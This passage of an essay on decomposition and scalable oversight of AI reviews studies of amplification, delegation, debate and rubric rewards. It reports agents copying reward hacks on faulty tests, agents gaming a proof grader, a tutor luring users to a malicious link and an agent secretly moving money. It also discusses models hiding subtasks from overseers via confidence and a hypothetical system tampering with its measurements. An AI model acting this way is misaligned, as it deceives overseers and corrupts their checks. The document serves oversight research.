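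The study doesn't establish why, but the main agent may not know what its subagents skipped. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Decomposition was supposed to make it easier for the person overseeing the agents to see how much work lies behind an answer, but here the division of labor makes it harder.

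### Cheating that spreads between copies

Christiano and colleagues suggested in 2018 that copies of a model have no office politics. If so, a team of copies should need little management. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) provides a test of this, with 17 experiments and about 20,000 agents.

Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and a correct program would fail it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent could cheat by adding a line that produced the wrong answer the faulty test required. Most of the experiments used copies of GPT-5.6 Luna.

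When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In other experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. The record marked any program that passed the visible tests as accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work.

Each agent was trying to solve its problem, as the 2018 argument assumed, rather than competing for status or pursuing private aims. The record indicated that cheating was an acceptable way to do so. When single agents were told in one sentence that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 also cheated, without having seen another agent do it.

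Ordinary management only partly prevented cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still copied it. A warning from an honest teammate worked well only if the cheat had not yet been marked as accepted in the record. In that case 20 percent of agents cheated, compared with 82 percent when it had been marked as accepted.

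Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbors. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

These agents worked on whole problems, which neither people nor models had broken into parts. The researcher also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results therefore apply directly to teams that share their work, but only indirectly to a tree of subquestions.

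Cheating has also started without anyone planting it. Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 open mathematical problems with a shared library of proofs. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter, they had correctly solved 37 in about an hour when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the other 34. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that an agent could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols without changing its text. The library automatically stored every proof that the grader accepted, so agents looking for good techniques found the false proofs.

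Christiano's plan to limit what each worker sees would block much of this. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing a cheat accepted in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. But some worker in the tree still has to read the subanswers and combine them. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that cheats can survive when a system combines several candidate answers, and that a system can start sending more work to the agents that cheat.

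## Experiments that use decomposition to help human overseers

Decomposition was originally meant to help people judge work that they can't judge unaided, but most of the language-model experiments needed no human judge, because a program could compare the result with an answer key. Ought's factored evaluation had tested the original use with people in every role. Since 2024, researchers have tested it with a language model doing the decomposition, and the results have depended heavily on the task.

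### Repairing programs in smaller pieces

In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had 30 programmers repair programs that GPT-4 had written for competition problems. Eleven of the programmers were experts, including six olympiad medalists. Every program failed at least one of its tests. In the assisted condition, a model first rewrote the program as several short functions, each with a description of its purpose. The rewritten program had to give the same outputs on the tests, so it still contained the bug.

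The researchers wanted the model to learn which ways of splitting a program help people most. They scored each one by how well and how quickly programmers could repair the result:

score = ∫₀ᵀ quality(t) dt,

where quality(t) is the share of tests that the program passes after t minutes of repair. Suppose a program passes no tests until someone fixes it completely. If that happens after 20 minutes of a 60-minute session, the score is 40. If it happens after 50 minutes, the score is 10. The researchers then showed the model five pairs of better and worse decompositions, with the programmers' comments on them. Using these examples, the model criticized its first attempt at splitting a new program, revised it, and chose the most promising version.

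With this help, non-experts fully repaired 63 percent of the programs, compared with 30 percent when they worked on the original code. Experts went from 57 to 90 percent. Non-experts with help did slightly better than experts without it. They also worked faster, and their programs passed an average of 68 percent of the tests after 12 minutes instead of 40. Most of the benefit came on hard problems.

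In one program, the model put two special cases into separate functions, and programmers quickly noticed that a third special case was missing. Ought's judges had often overlooked missing evidence, so it is encouraging that a good decomposition can make a gap easier to see.

However, people can't easily tell which decompositions will help them. Wen and colleagues showed participants two versions of a program and asked which would be easier to repair. The participants chose correctly 49.5 percent of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 chose correctly 78 percent of the time after seeing examples.

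The task was also easier than oversight because every program the programmers had to repair was faulty, and they had sample tests to try their repairs on. An overseer usually has to find out whether anything is wrong at all. The researchers also didn't test subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

### Sending the uncertain parts to people

An overseer who gets help from a model may simply start agreeing with it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) with people who checked facts in AI outputs. People relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Rishub Jain later led two larger projects that included decomposition.

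The first was Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which appeared in May. The participants were members of the public with experience of rating AI outputs. On most of the test questions, they were the weaker party, as human overseers of a very capable system would be. Unaided, they answered 50 percent correctly, compared with 69 percent for GPT-5-mini. In the condition called subtask delegation, each question went through these steps:

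1. GPT-5-mini breaks the question into subtasks, about nine on average, and answers each one with a confidence score.
2. A person answers every subtask for which the model's confidence is below 80 percent. The person can also override the model's other answers.
3. GPT-5-mini combines all the answers into a final one.

This reverses the roles in the amplification step. Here the model splits up the question and combines the answers, and the person fills in gaps.

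The researchers tested delegation on 191 questions about which GPT-5-mini was especially unsure, since human help seemed most likely to matter there. They used 69 of these to tune their methods for choosing between human and AI answers, and reported results for the other 122. The table gives the number of correct answers, with the majority view of about three people counting as the human answer:

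| Type of question | Questions | People alone | Model alone | Delegation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FACTS Search (facts to look up online) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Three deception datasets | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
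| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Xu and colleagues report gains of 10, 25 and 18 percentage points on the first three types, which amount to only eight more correct answers in total. Over all 122 questions, people did worse with delegation than alone.

The gain on FACTS Search makes the most sense. Many of its questions require looking up one fact to find the next, such as who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born. Each lookup is a self-contained subtask, and nearly half of the subtasks went to people, who could search the web. On QuALITY, only 0.5 percent of the subtasks went to people and the final score was the same as the model's own, so the gain is mostly evidence that the model could read long stories better than the participants could.

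Delegation did badly when the difficulty lay in fitting the pieces together. On some logic puzzles, GPT-5-mini translated each character's statement into formal logic but didn't create a subtask for working out which statements could be true together. On some GPQA questions, it answered every subtask with at least 90 percent confidence, sent none to a person, and still got the final answer wrong. (The drop on GPQA may look worse than it was. The correct option always came first, and participants chose the first option unusually often on this dataset, which probably raised their unaided score.)

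### A deception question that turned into gardening advice

Delegation reduced accuracy to zero on the deception datasets, according to Xu and colleagues' detailed results, although they summarize the change as zero points.

One of the datasets, Hidden Agenda, contains conversations between a person and an AI tutor. In some of them, the tutor had secret instructions to get the person to do something unsafe. Participants had to say whether the assistant's behavior was suspicious. One conversation went through the procedure like this:

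1. A person talks to the tutor about gardening. Along the way, the tutor tries to get the person to click on a malicious link. The correct answer is that its behavior is suspicious.
2. GPT-5-mini breaks the item into ten subtasks. They concern matters such as removing weeds, choosing groundcover plants and keeping cats away.
3. It sends subtasks to a person only if it is unsure of them. In this dataset, it kept 96 percent for itself.
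4. It combines the answers, which contain a good deal about gardening and nothing about the tutor's motives. The final answer is wrong.

The failure occurred during decomposition, when the model split up the subject of the conversation instead of the question about it. Every subanswer could still have been correct. A person reading the whole transcript at least knows what to look for. On the full set of Hidden Agenda test questions, unaided people were right 83 percent of the time, slightly more often than the model.

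The other two datasets had similar problems. In one SHADE-Arena transcript, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account. The model produced 14 subtasks about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered all of them confidently, and sent none to a person. In Web of Lies, an assistant may defend a false answer. The subtasks checked the false claim, but the ones sent to people covered sources and other possible motives and did not directly address whether the assistant was deceptive.

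The last step may have had another fault. About a third of the conversations in these datasets are innocent, so a procedure that always answered "not suspicious" should have got some of them right. Unless all 17 test items were deceptive, the combined answers must sometimes have been wrong in other ways too.

Using the model's confidence to decide which subtasks people see is itself a weakness, because people are least likely to see the ones on which the model is confidently mistaken. On the deception questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A deceptive model could also hide a subtask from the overseer just by reporting high confidence.

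### A revised method that states the objective

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in a much larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, published in October. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, most of them about topics relevant to oversight, such as deception and unsafe actions by AI agents.

In their version, Google's Gemini 3 Flash first states the overall objective, then divides the task and explains how each subtask relates to that objective. It answers each subtask several times and uses the share of answers that agree as its confidence. Confident answers appear as suggestions that the person can edit, and the person fills in the rest. The model then either splits the unresolved subtasks further or proposes a final answer for the person to review.

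Accuracy on deception no longer collapsed. On SHADE-Arena, people using delegation were right 72 percent of the time, compared with about 61 percent unaided. Stating the objective probably helped, although the two studies also used different models and different sets of questions. But Gemini alone also scored 72 percent.

Across all the questions, accuracy rose from 62.5 percent unaided to 64.5 percent with delegation. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. For a typical 1,000 questions, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

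| | People alone | People with delegation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right when Gemini is right (634 questions) | 493 | 565 |
| Right when Gemini is wrong (366 questions) | 132 | 80 |
| Right in total | 625 | 645 |

The second row matters most for oversight, because a person who disagrees with Gemini when it is wrong can prevent a mistake, while a person who agrees when it is right adds nothing the developer didn't already have. With delegation, people disagreed with Gemini's wrong answers much less often. Someone who could always tell whether to trust Gemini or the unaided person would be right on 766 questions. If the person used delegation, that number would fall to 714, even though delegation made people more accurate on average.

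An overseer who copied all of Gemini's answers would be right on 634 questions, more than the unaided participants, but would never catch any of its errors. Average accuracy therefore can't distinguish better judgment from greater deference. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments in which simple oversight methods had no overall advantage, and argues that researchers should always check whether a method beats simply deferring to the model.

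The small overall gain was also uneven. Roughly half of it came from a dataset of only 120 questions about bias and fairness, where accuracy rose by more than 30 points. On questions about household robots, people became better at approving safe plans and worse at rejecting detailed but unsafe ones, where their accuracy fell from 90 to 85 percent.

Help other than decomposition also had this effect. In another condition, people saw three candidate answers from a Claude model, each with a short rationale. On questions that Claude got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent.

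### How subquestions can steer a person

One of the study's examples shows how a decomposition can lead people to the wrong answer without containing an obvious mistake. A user told an AI system that writing for streaming audiences is changing the art, and participants had to say which of two replies the user preferred. Reply A engages with the point and ends with a question, while Reply B opens with generic reassurance. The user preferred A, and all three unaided participants chose it.

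With delegation, the participants received subquestions that Gemini had already answered. One asked which reply gave more empathetic and detailed reassurance, and Gemini suggested B. Another showed that most of B's remaining text also appeared in A, which might have counted against B, but no conclusion was drawn from this. A third asked which reply was better overall, and Gemini again suggested B. All three participants chose B.

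The last subquestion is simply the original task, and the first assumes that reassurance is what matters. Gemini had turned its own preference into something that looked like a chain of reasoning. (Participants didn't see the earlier conversation in this dataset, so disagreeing with the user's choice isn't always an error.)

Delegation could also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Another question required identifying a Danish film director from the differences between his birth year and those of two other people. Gemini's own final answer was right, but the three participants each received different starting facts, and each ended up with a different wrong director. In one case, the right name came up in the first round but dropped out in the second.

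Help may also make people more confident than it should. Participants who could delegate reported higher confidence, so a rule that took the more confident answer, the person's or the model's, chose the person's more often. The combined answers were half a point less accurate than when people worked unaided, though this difference could be due to chance. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found something similar with an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

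### How far to trust the comparison

The figures from Shi and colleagues are observational, because the researchers ran the conditions as separate online studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random. For the household-robot questions, 11 people worked unaided and 43 used delegation, so a few unusually careful people in the unaided group could have affected the comparison.

A small technical fault also accounted for most of delegation's apparent advantage on one dataset until the researchers corrected it. The software that read people's answers had discarded 26 percent of the unaided responses but almost none of those from delegation.

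A more basic limitation is that participants did little of the work that delegation was meant to give them. On CulturalBench, the largest dataset, Gemini answered 96 percent of the subtasks, and in 86.5 percent of sessions it left none for the person to answer. For that dataset at least, the study tested how people review a decomposition that a model has already completed. People might correct more errors if they had to answer the subquestions before seeing the model's answers. Shi and colleagues suggest trying this, as well as Jain and colleagues' approach of showing people evidence without a verdict.

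The programmers could run a repaired program to see whether it passed, which gave them evidence that didn't depend on the model's output. Someone judging two replies to a worried writer has no such test. The model that helped the programmers had also learned from which decompositions led to successful repairs, while Gemini's subquestions had no comparable record.

### Dividing supervision by expertise

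Some judgments are hard to split because every part of the evidence bears on every other part. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes leaving such tasks whole and dividing the possible answers among specialists. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can often rule out heart disease.

Suppose that a question has K possible answers, each belonging to one specialist's field. The procedure picks a specialist at random, who looks at the whole question and says whether the answer lies in that field. Usually it doesn't, and the specialist rules out one option. If q is the share of these questions on which the AI system avoided the option that the specialist ruled out, its accuracy is on average

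(K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, a wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the option the specialist ruled out. If the system chooses that option on 10 percent of questions, it is probably wrong on about 30 percent. The formula gives the same result, an accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70 percent.

Ruling out one option provides less information than naming the right one, so the method needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many labels for the same precision, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. With four options and 70 percent accuracy, that is about four times as many. With 16 options and 20 percent accuracy, it is 71 times as many. The researchers had this problem when they tested a model on sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. They estimated its accuracy at 19 percent from ordinary labels and 11 percent from rejections alone. The second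 estimate had a very large margin of error, although it used 15 times as many rejections as there were ordinary labels. On medical abstracts, the two estimates were much closer, at 70 and 69 percent.

Yin and colleagues simulated the specialists in these experiments by generating rejections from answer keys, so every specialist was always right about their own field. The method also requires fields that don't overlap much and a fixed list of answers. It estimates how often a system is right over many questions, which helps in comparing systems, but a doctor can't tell from one cardiologist's "no" whether the system's diagnosis of a particular patient is correct.

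### What happens if a model trains on these judgments

None of these experiments repeatedly trained a model on the judgments that people made with its help, as iterated amplification requires. A decomposition that helps people once may stop helping when the model can learn how they respond to it.

Shi and colleagues' results suggest why this could go badly. With delegation, people failed to correct about 286 of Gemini's 366 errors per 1,000 questions, compared with 234 when unaided. A developer who used those judgments as rewards could reward many of the errors. The model might also learn which subquestions lead people to agree with it. Gemini produced the slanted subquestions about the two replies without being trained to, and rewarding agreement would make them more common.

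Wen and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to train the model that splits up programs. Their score would be a fairly safe reward because it depends on whether people succeed in repairing the program. But computing it requires tests that can identify a correct program, and nobody has such tests for the tasks iterated amplification is meant for. Asking people which decomposition they find most helpful would be a poor substitute, since their guesses were no better than chance.

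Two projects come closer to training on human judgments of this kind. Yin and colleagues used their accuracy estimates to guide an automatic search for better agent designs, and the resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. However, the simulated specialists could not be misled. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a system that breaks a non-expert's intention into a tree of small decisions and uses the person's responses as rewards in reinforcement learning. Those responses help identify what the person wants, which is a different problem from catching a model that misrepresents its own work.

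The experiments also did not test a model with an incentive to hide something from the person it was helping. The gardening subtasks were an accident, and GPT-4 had no incentive to disguise its bugs. The two large studies did not compare delegation with other aids such as AI critics and debate, in which a second system has an incentive to point out what the first has omitted.

Researchers could test this directly with questions whose answers they know but don't use in training. They could train a model for several rounds on judgments that people make with its help, and count how many of its errors people catch after each round. If that count fell while people's average accuracy rose, the model would be learning to get people to agree with it faster than they were learning to oversee it.

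## How frontier models are supervised today, and why decomposition is not the standard method

Developers of the most capable models train them partly on human judgments, but usually on judgments of whole answers. They add other signals where people are too slow, too expensive or too easy to mislead. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), presents the signals roughly in order of how hard the task is to judge:

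| Signal | How it works | Where it runs out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | People write good answers and the model imitates them | Good answers are expensive to write, and they don't show which of two flawed answers is better |
| Automatic checks | A program tests the answer, and the result is the reward | Many requests have no such test |
| Preference feedback | People compare answers, and the model trains to produce what they prefer | People can't judge the answer, or judge it badly |
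| AI critics | A model points out mistakes before a person judges | The person can't tell whether the criticism is right |
| Debate | Two copies of a model criticize each other's output before a judge | Researchers are still testing when it works |

Written principles can replace some of the human judgments. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a list of rules. The developer then uses the results for further training.

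Developers seldom publish how much of each training signal they use for a particular model. The system cards they publish with a release mostly cover tests of the finished product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, opens with evaluations of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards against misuse.

One known fault of preference feedback is that reward models tend to score longer answers higher, even when they aren't better. This may be because the people comparing answers preferred those with more information, which are usually longer, or relied on length when they were tired or couldn't judge the content.

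DeepMind plans to use amplified oversight for answers that people can't judge. The goal is feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the AI system's reasons for an answer and could reflect on it without limit. This resembles the ideal that HCH was meant to define, but DeepMind mainly proposes having AI systems show a person which parts of an answer need attention, rather than using a tree of people.

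Its example is a contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify it, but a second AI system could point to a flaw in a few lines, which a person could judge quickly. This still splits up the work, but the critic picks out one piece, so nobody has to divide the whole contract in advance. Critiques help less with omissions. If the critic says the contract has no termination clause, the person has to search thousands of pages to confirm it.

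William Saunders, who had led Ought's movie-review study, trained critics of this kind at OpenAI in 2022 with several of the researchers behind the book summaries. According to DeepMind's plan, the critics consistently helped people find problems in summaries. In 2024, other researchers trained a critic to find bugs in code, and people who used it caught more bugs than people without help.

### Debate experiments

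Debate has a longer record of experiments, with mixed results. Most early experiments used reading comprehension questions and hid the text from the judge, apart from short quotations. Two studies from 2022 with human debaters found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy. A 2023 study found an improvement with strong human debaters, but not when GPT-4 took their place. In 2024, training models to debate against themselves raised accuracy by about 4 percent.

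Some of debate's successes may come from hiding the text from the judge. In 2024, DeepMind researchers found that when debaters and judge had the same information, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weaker judge model directly. Another study that year, in which people who couldn't program judged debates about code, had mostly negative results.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models were most persuasive when they defended positions that matched their own beliefs, which supports one of debate's assumptions. But they sometimes produced more elaborate and higher-quality arguments for the opposite side, and a judge could easily mistake those qualities for a sign of truth.

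*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate, so that answers they already knew wouldn't count as a success. Debate helped the human judges. In one setting with AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85 to 90.40 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26 to 78.95 percent. The rise was only just statistically significant, and the fall was not significant. Still, a developer replacing human judges with cheaper models can't assume that debate will help the models as it helped people.

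Part of the trouble is finding a suitable task, because ordinary preference feedback works well enough on simple tasks, and training with debate never gets started on tasks that are too complex for current models. Hiding information from a judge also doesn't reproduce the real situation, in which the AI system may know more than the person and also reason and persuade better. Iterated amplification has the same problem, so it is hard to show a developer that either method is worth the extra work.

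### Rubrics

Decomposition has spread more clearly in grading. Many developers and researchers want to use reinforcement learning on questions whose answers no program can check, such as requests for medical advice. They can grade these answers with a rubric, which divides quality into separate criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake.

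*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a standard way to turn a rubric into a reward. A language model reads the answer and decides whether each criterion holds. Desired properties have positive weights and undesired ones negative weights. Ignoring the minus signs when adding up, the reward is

(weights of desired criteria that hold + weights of undesired criteria that don't hold) / (sum of all weights).

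Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain, and two answers are graded with this invented rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the person to call emergency services | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why chest pain can be urgent | 3 | No | Yes |
| Is brief | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests waiting until morning | −3 | No | Yes |

Answers A and B each earn 9 of 12 points (5 + 1 + 3 and 5 + 3 + 1), so both receive a reward of 0.75. But B contradicts itself on the point that matters most, while A only lacks an explanation. A larger penalty would fix this case, but no set of weights will account for every way criteria can interact, and training rewards a model for finding the interactions that the weights miss.

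Rubrics resemble Ought's factored evaluation, since the judge makes several narrow decisions. But the judge can read the entire answer, so splitting up the evaluation doesn't hide any of it. The rule for combining the decisions is also fixed in advance, whereas a person in iterated amplification would decide how to weigh the subanswers for each question.

Language models can also write the criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model drafts a rubric from a question and a reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several leading models propose criteria and merges their proposals into one checklist. A program then checks whatever it can, such as a date or the letter of a multiple-choice option, and a model judges the rest.

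The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics as both a supplement to automatic checks and a substitute for them. In one study it covers, combining the two worked better than using either alone. So developers do use decomposition for questions that no program can check, but they apply it to judging the answer, which the model still produces as a whole.

### Training on a model's own longer reasoning

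Leading models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers train them on the attempts that succeed. One early version, the Self-Taught Reasoner (2022), works like this:

1. The model reasons its way through a set of problems with known answers.
2. A program discards the attempts that end in a wrong answer.
3. The model trains on the remaining attempts, and the improved model starts again.

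Reinforcement learning with automatic checks works on the same principle, making successful attempts more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely.

This has much in common with iterated amplification. If a model solves a problem on 20 percent of its attempts, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83 percent. The model with the checker is therefore far better than the model alone, and training moves the model towards that level. Longer reasoning has a similar effect, with one copy of the model working through several steps where an amplified system would consult several copies. In both methods, the slower system produces the training examples for the next model.

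The Self-Taught Reasoner teaches a model to write better reasoning, while the distillation step in iterated amplification teaches it to answer without any. More importantly, in iterated amplification the model is supposed to learn its goal from a person's decompositions. In the Self-Taught Reasoner, the answer key defines success, and nobody has to approve the steps. This makes the method closer to AlphaZero, which can rely on the result of each game.

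Checking only the final answer also lets bad reasoning through. A random guess on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time, and when it is, the reasoning given for it becomes a training example. Without an answer key, the loop has no outside measure of correctness and no human judgment to replace it.

### Rewarding steps or results

Ought described process-based and outcome-based training as two ends of a spectrum. Suppose an AI system designs bus timetables. With process-based training, a planner reads each proposal and rewards the ones whose reasoning makes sense. With outcome-based training, the city runs the timetable for six months and the reward depends on the number of passengers.

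Christiano described the dilemma in a 2023 LessWrong discussion of the post *Introducing Superalignment*. If people evaluate an AI system's proposals without trying them, the system can't benefit from knowing about consequences that its overseers don't foresee. The planner might reject an odd timetable that would have worked very well. If people evaluate results, the system's surest way to a high reward may be to interfere with the measurement, for instance by taking control of the passenger counters. Christiano worried more about the second danger in the long run. But he added that a large gap in performance between the two approaches would be a warning sign for process-based training too, since it would indicate that the model understood things its overseers didn't.

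At the time, he thought process-based feedback was about as competitive as outcome-based feedback in most domains, though the gap could grow quickly. He expected real systems to use a messy combination of the two.

Developers still supervise some reasoning steps. The survey of rubrics describes criteria that penalize spurious steps in mathematical arguments that a check of the final answer alone would miss. However, DeepMind's plan warns against training a model on the output of a system that monitors it for bad behavior, because the model may learn to hide the behavior. Rewarding reasoning that looks good carries a similar risk, because the more a developer trains on the visible steps, the less those steps may reveal about how the model reached its answer.

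### A proof that agents could divide

The largest recent success of decomposition is in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995 in a 129-page paper. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had started a community effort to formalize the proof in 2024, congratulated the company in Xena's *FLT* (2026) and acknowledged that it had finished first.

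Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, explain how the dozens of agents divided the work. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that stores the proof as a graph:

1. An agent splits a statement into smaller statements from which it follows.
2. Other agents ask the graph which unproved statements are ready to work on.
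3. An agent proves one of them in a separate file, which Lean can check independently of the rest.
4. Once all the smaller statements have proofs, the original statement does too.

In November, Anthropic repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. The agents received 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the first proof. One agent led the other 999, and they claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database. They finished in 28.7 hours. The new proof was a seventh as long as the first and took a third as many output tokens.

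Formal proofs have the same advantages as the 2018 puzzles. A statement in Lean contains everything it needs, so it means the same to every agent. The laws of logic guarantee that correct parts make a correct whole. Lean rejects a false step whether it is a mistake or a trick, so errors don't build up and the agents don't have to trust one another. Unlike in 2018, the agents found most of the decomposition themselves, although people chose the milestones.

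But the decomposition doesn't help with supervision here. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared parts of the first proof with the papers behind it and found that the intermediate results don't always match. Some apply only to the special curves that the proof needs, and others use different definitions. These differences don't cast doubt on the theorem, because Lean checks that the whole argument proves the standard statement from standard axioms alone. A person has to check that the final statement correctly expresses the theorem, and can then accept the proof without understanding any of the 29,500 steps. A transit plan has no equivalent of Lean, so a person who didn't understand its steps would have no reason to accept it.

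### Tasks that resist splitting

One obvious explanation for why developers did not adopt iterated amplification for everything else is that too many important tasks don't decompose. Ought's judges missed sarcasm that was clear from the full review, and teams of agents did worse than one agent on a planning task. *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, a question posted on a forum, describes the impression that Ought's experiments had made many people pessimistic.

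Critics also argue on theoretical grounds that some computations have to happen in sequence, so no realistic number of parallel workers can speed them up much. Copies of a model can work one after another instead, but each has to pass on everything the next one needs. Ought's relay programmers showed that much of this information can get lost in the notes.

This explanation of what developers did has two weaknesses. First, according to the forum question, Ought chose to use very short, isolated tasks, and iterated amplification doesn't require them. A copy of a model could work on its part for a week. Second, developers didn't try the full method on a range of real tasks and find that it failed. In OpenAI's one large test, the model summarized books reasonably well by the standards of the time. If some tasks can't be split, that would explain why a developer used the method selectively, but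 not why it isn't used on tasks that can be split.

### The cost of splitting tasks

Even when a task can be split, training a model on the whole task may be cheaper and produce better results. Ought's researchers expected this unless their tools improved. In the Anthropic study of question decomposition, isolating the subquestions made the reasoning more faithful but the answers less accurate. Developers who compete on accuracy have little reason to accept that loss, particularly if customers can't see the benefit.

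An Ought co-founder once said the company was interested in decomposition because it might be a safer way to train powerful AI if it could scale as well as end-to-end training. Nobody has fairly tested whether it scales that well. The Anthropic study prompted a finished model but didn't train one to decompose questions well. OpenAI had no model trained on whole books to compare with its book model. Christiano estimated in 2023 that process-based feedback was still competitive, which also counts against the idea that developers had already found it inferior.

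### Models that needed less help

The models in the 2018 experiments had to learn everything through the amplification loop. A language model has already been trained on a large part of what people have written before a developer starts giving feedback, and it can often do a task after seeing a few examples. A modest number of human comparisons may then be enough to elicit the behavior the developer wants. OpenAI's book project is good evidence for this, since feedback on summaries of opening pages was enough to train a model to summarize whole novels.

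A model trained on people's preferences will look good to the people judging it, even where they are mistaken. In the card for its September 2026 models, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. This change makes it harder to argue that simple feedback has solved the problem, though it doesn't show that decomposition would have prevented the incidents.

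A related explanation is that developers can still check most of what they train. Programs can run code and verify mathematical answers, and both fields are commercially valuable. In a forum debate about handing safety research over to AI systems, one participant used iterated amplification to illustrate how safety might carry over from one model to the next. But in practice, the participant expected developers to train agents mostly on automatically generated tasks with reliable answers and add a little scalable oversight at the end.

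The reply was that this leaves out the hardest step, which is explaining why a model that does well on tasks with an answer key should also do well, and honestly, on tasks without one. Preference feedback on ordinary requests doesn't settle this, because people can judge most of those too. If developers could do without amplification because they had checkable tasks, the need for it will grow as models take on work that nobody can check. The spread of rubrics fits this prediction, since researchers developed them largely for questions where automatic rewards don't work.

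### The effect of obfuscated arguments

A commenter in the same 2023 LessWrong discussion suggested that interest in debate and iterated amplification had declined because of the 2020 result on obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can locate the error. The timing is consistent with this explanation, and the result applies to both methods.

Two participants with direct knowledge disagreed. A researcher answering for OpenAI didn't understand why many people had changed their minds so much, since in the researcher's view there had never been good reason to believe that either method would scale indefinitely. Nor did the researcher expect the problem to be a major obstacle for some time on the tasks OpenAI cared about most. Christiano, who had co-discovered the problem, thought it was a large part of why the methods probably wouldn't scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress.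 But he saw little indication that it mattered in practice for systems modestly more capable than people, and he doubted that it was a major factor in most researchers' choice of projects.

OpenAI's record supports them, since the company published the book project, with Christiano as one of the project's managers, nine months after the result appeared. The result may have had more influence on researchers outside the large companies, because they had only the theory to rely on.

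The OpenAI researcher's more mundane explanation was that people weren't interested in more toy tasks or experiments without AI, and that language models hadn't been good enough to do much beyond writing critiques. Christiano likewise regretted that the work with GPT-3 had been premature. This explanation was plausible in 2023, but it can't explain why the method is still not standard in 2026, when 1,000 agents can divide up a proof in little more than a day.

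### Ought, Christiano and OpenAI

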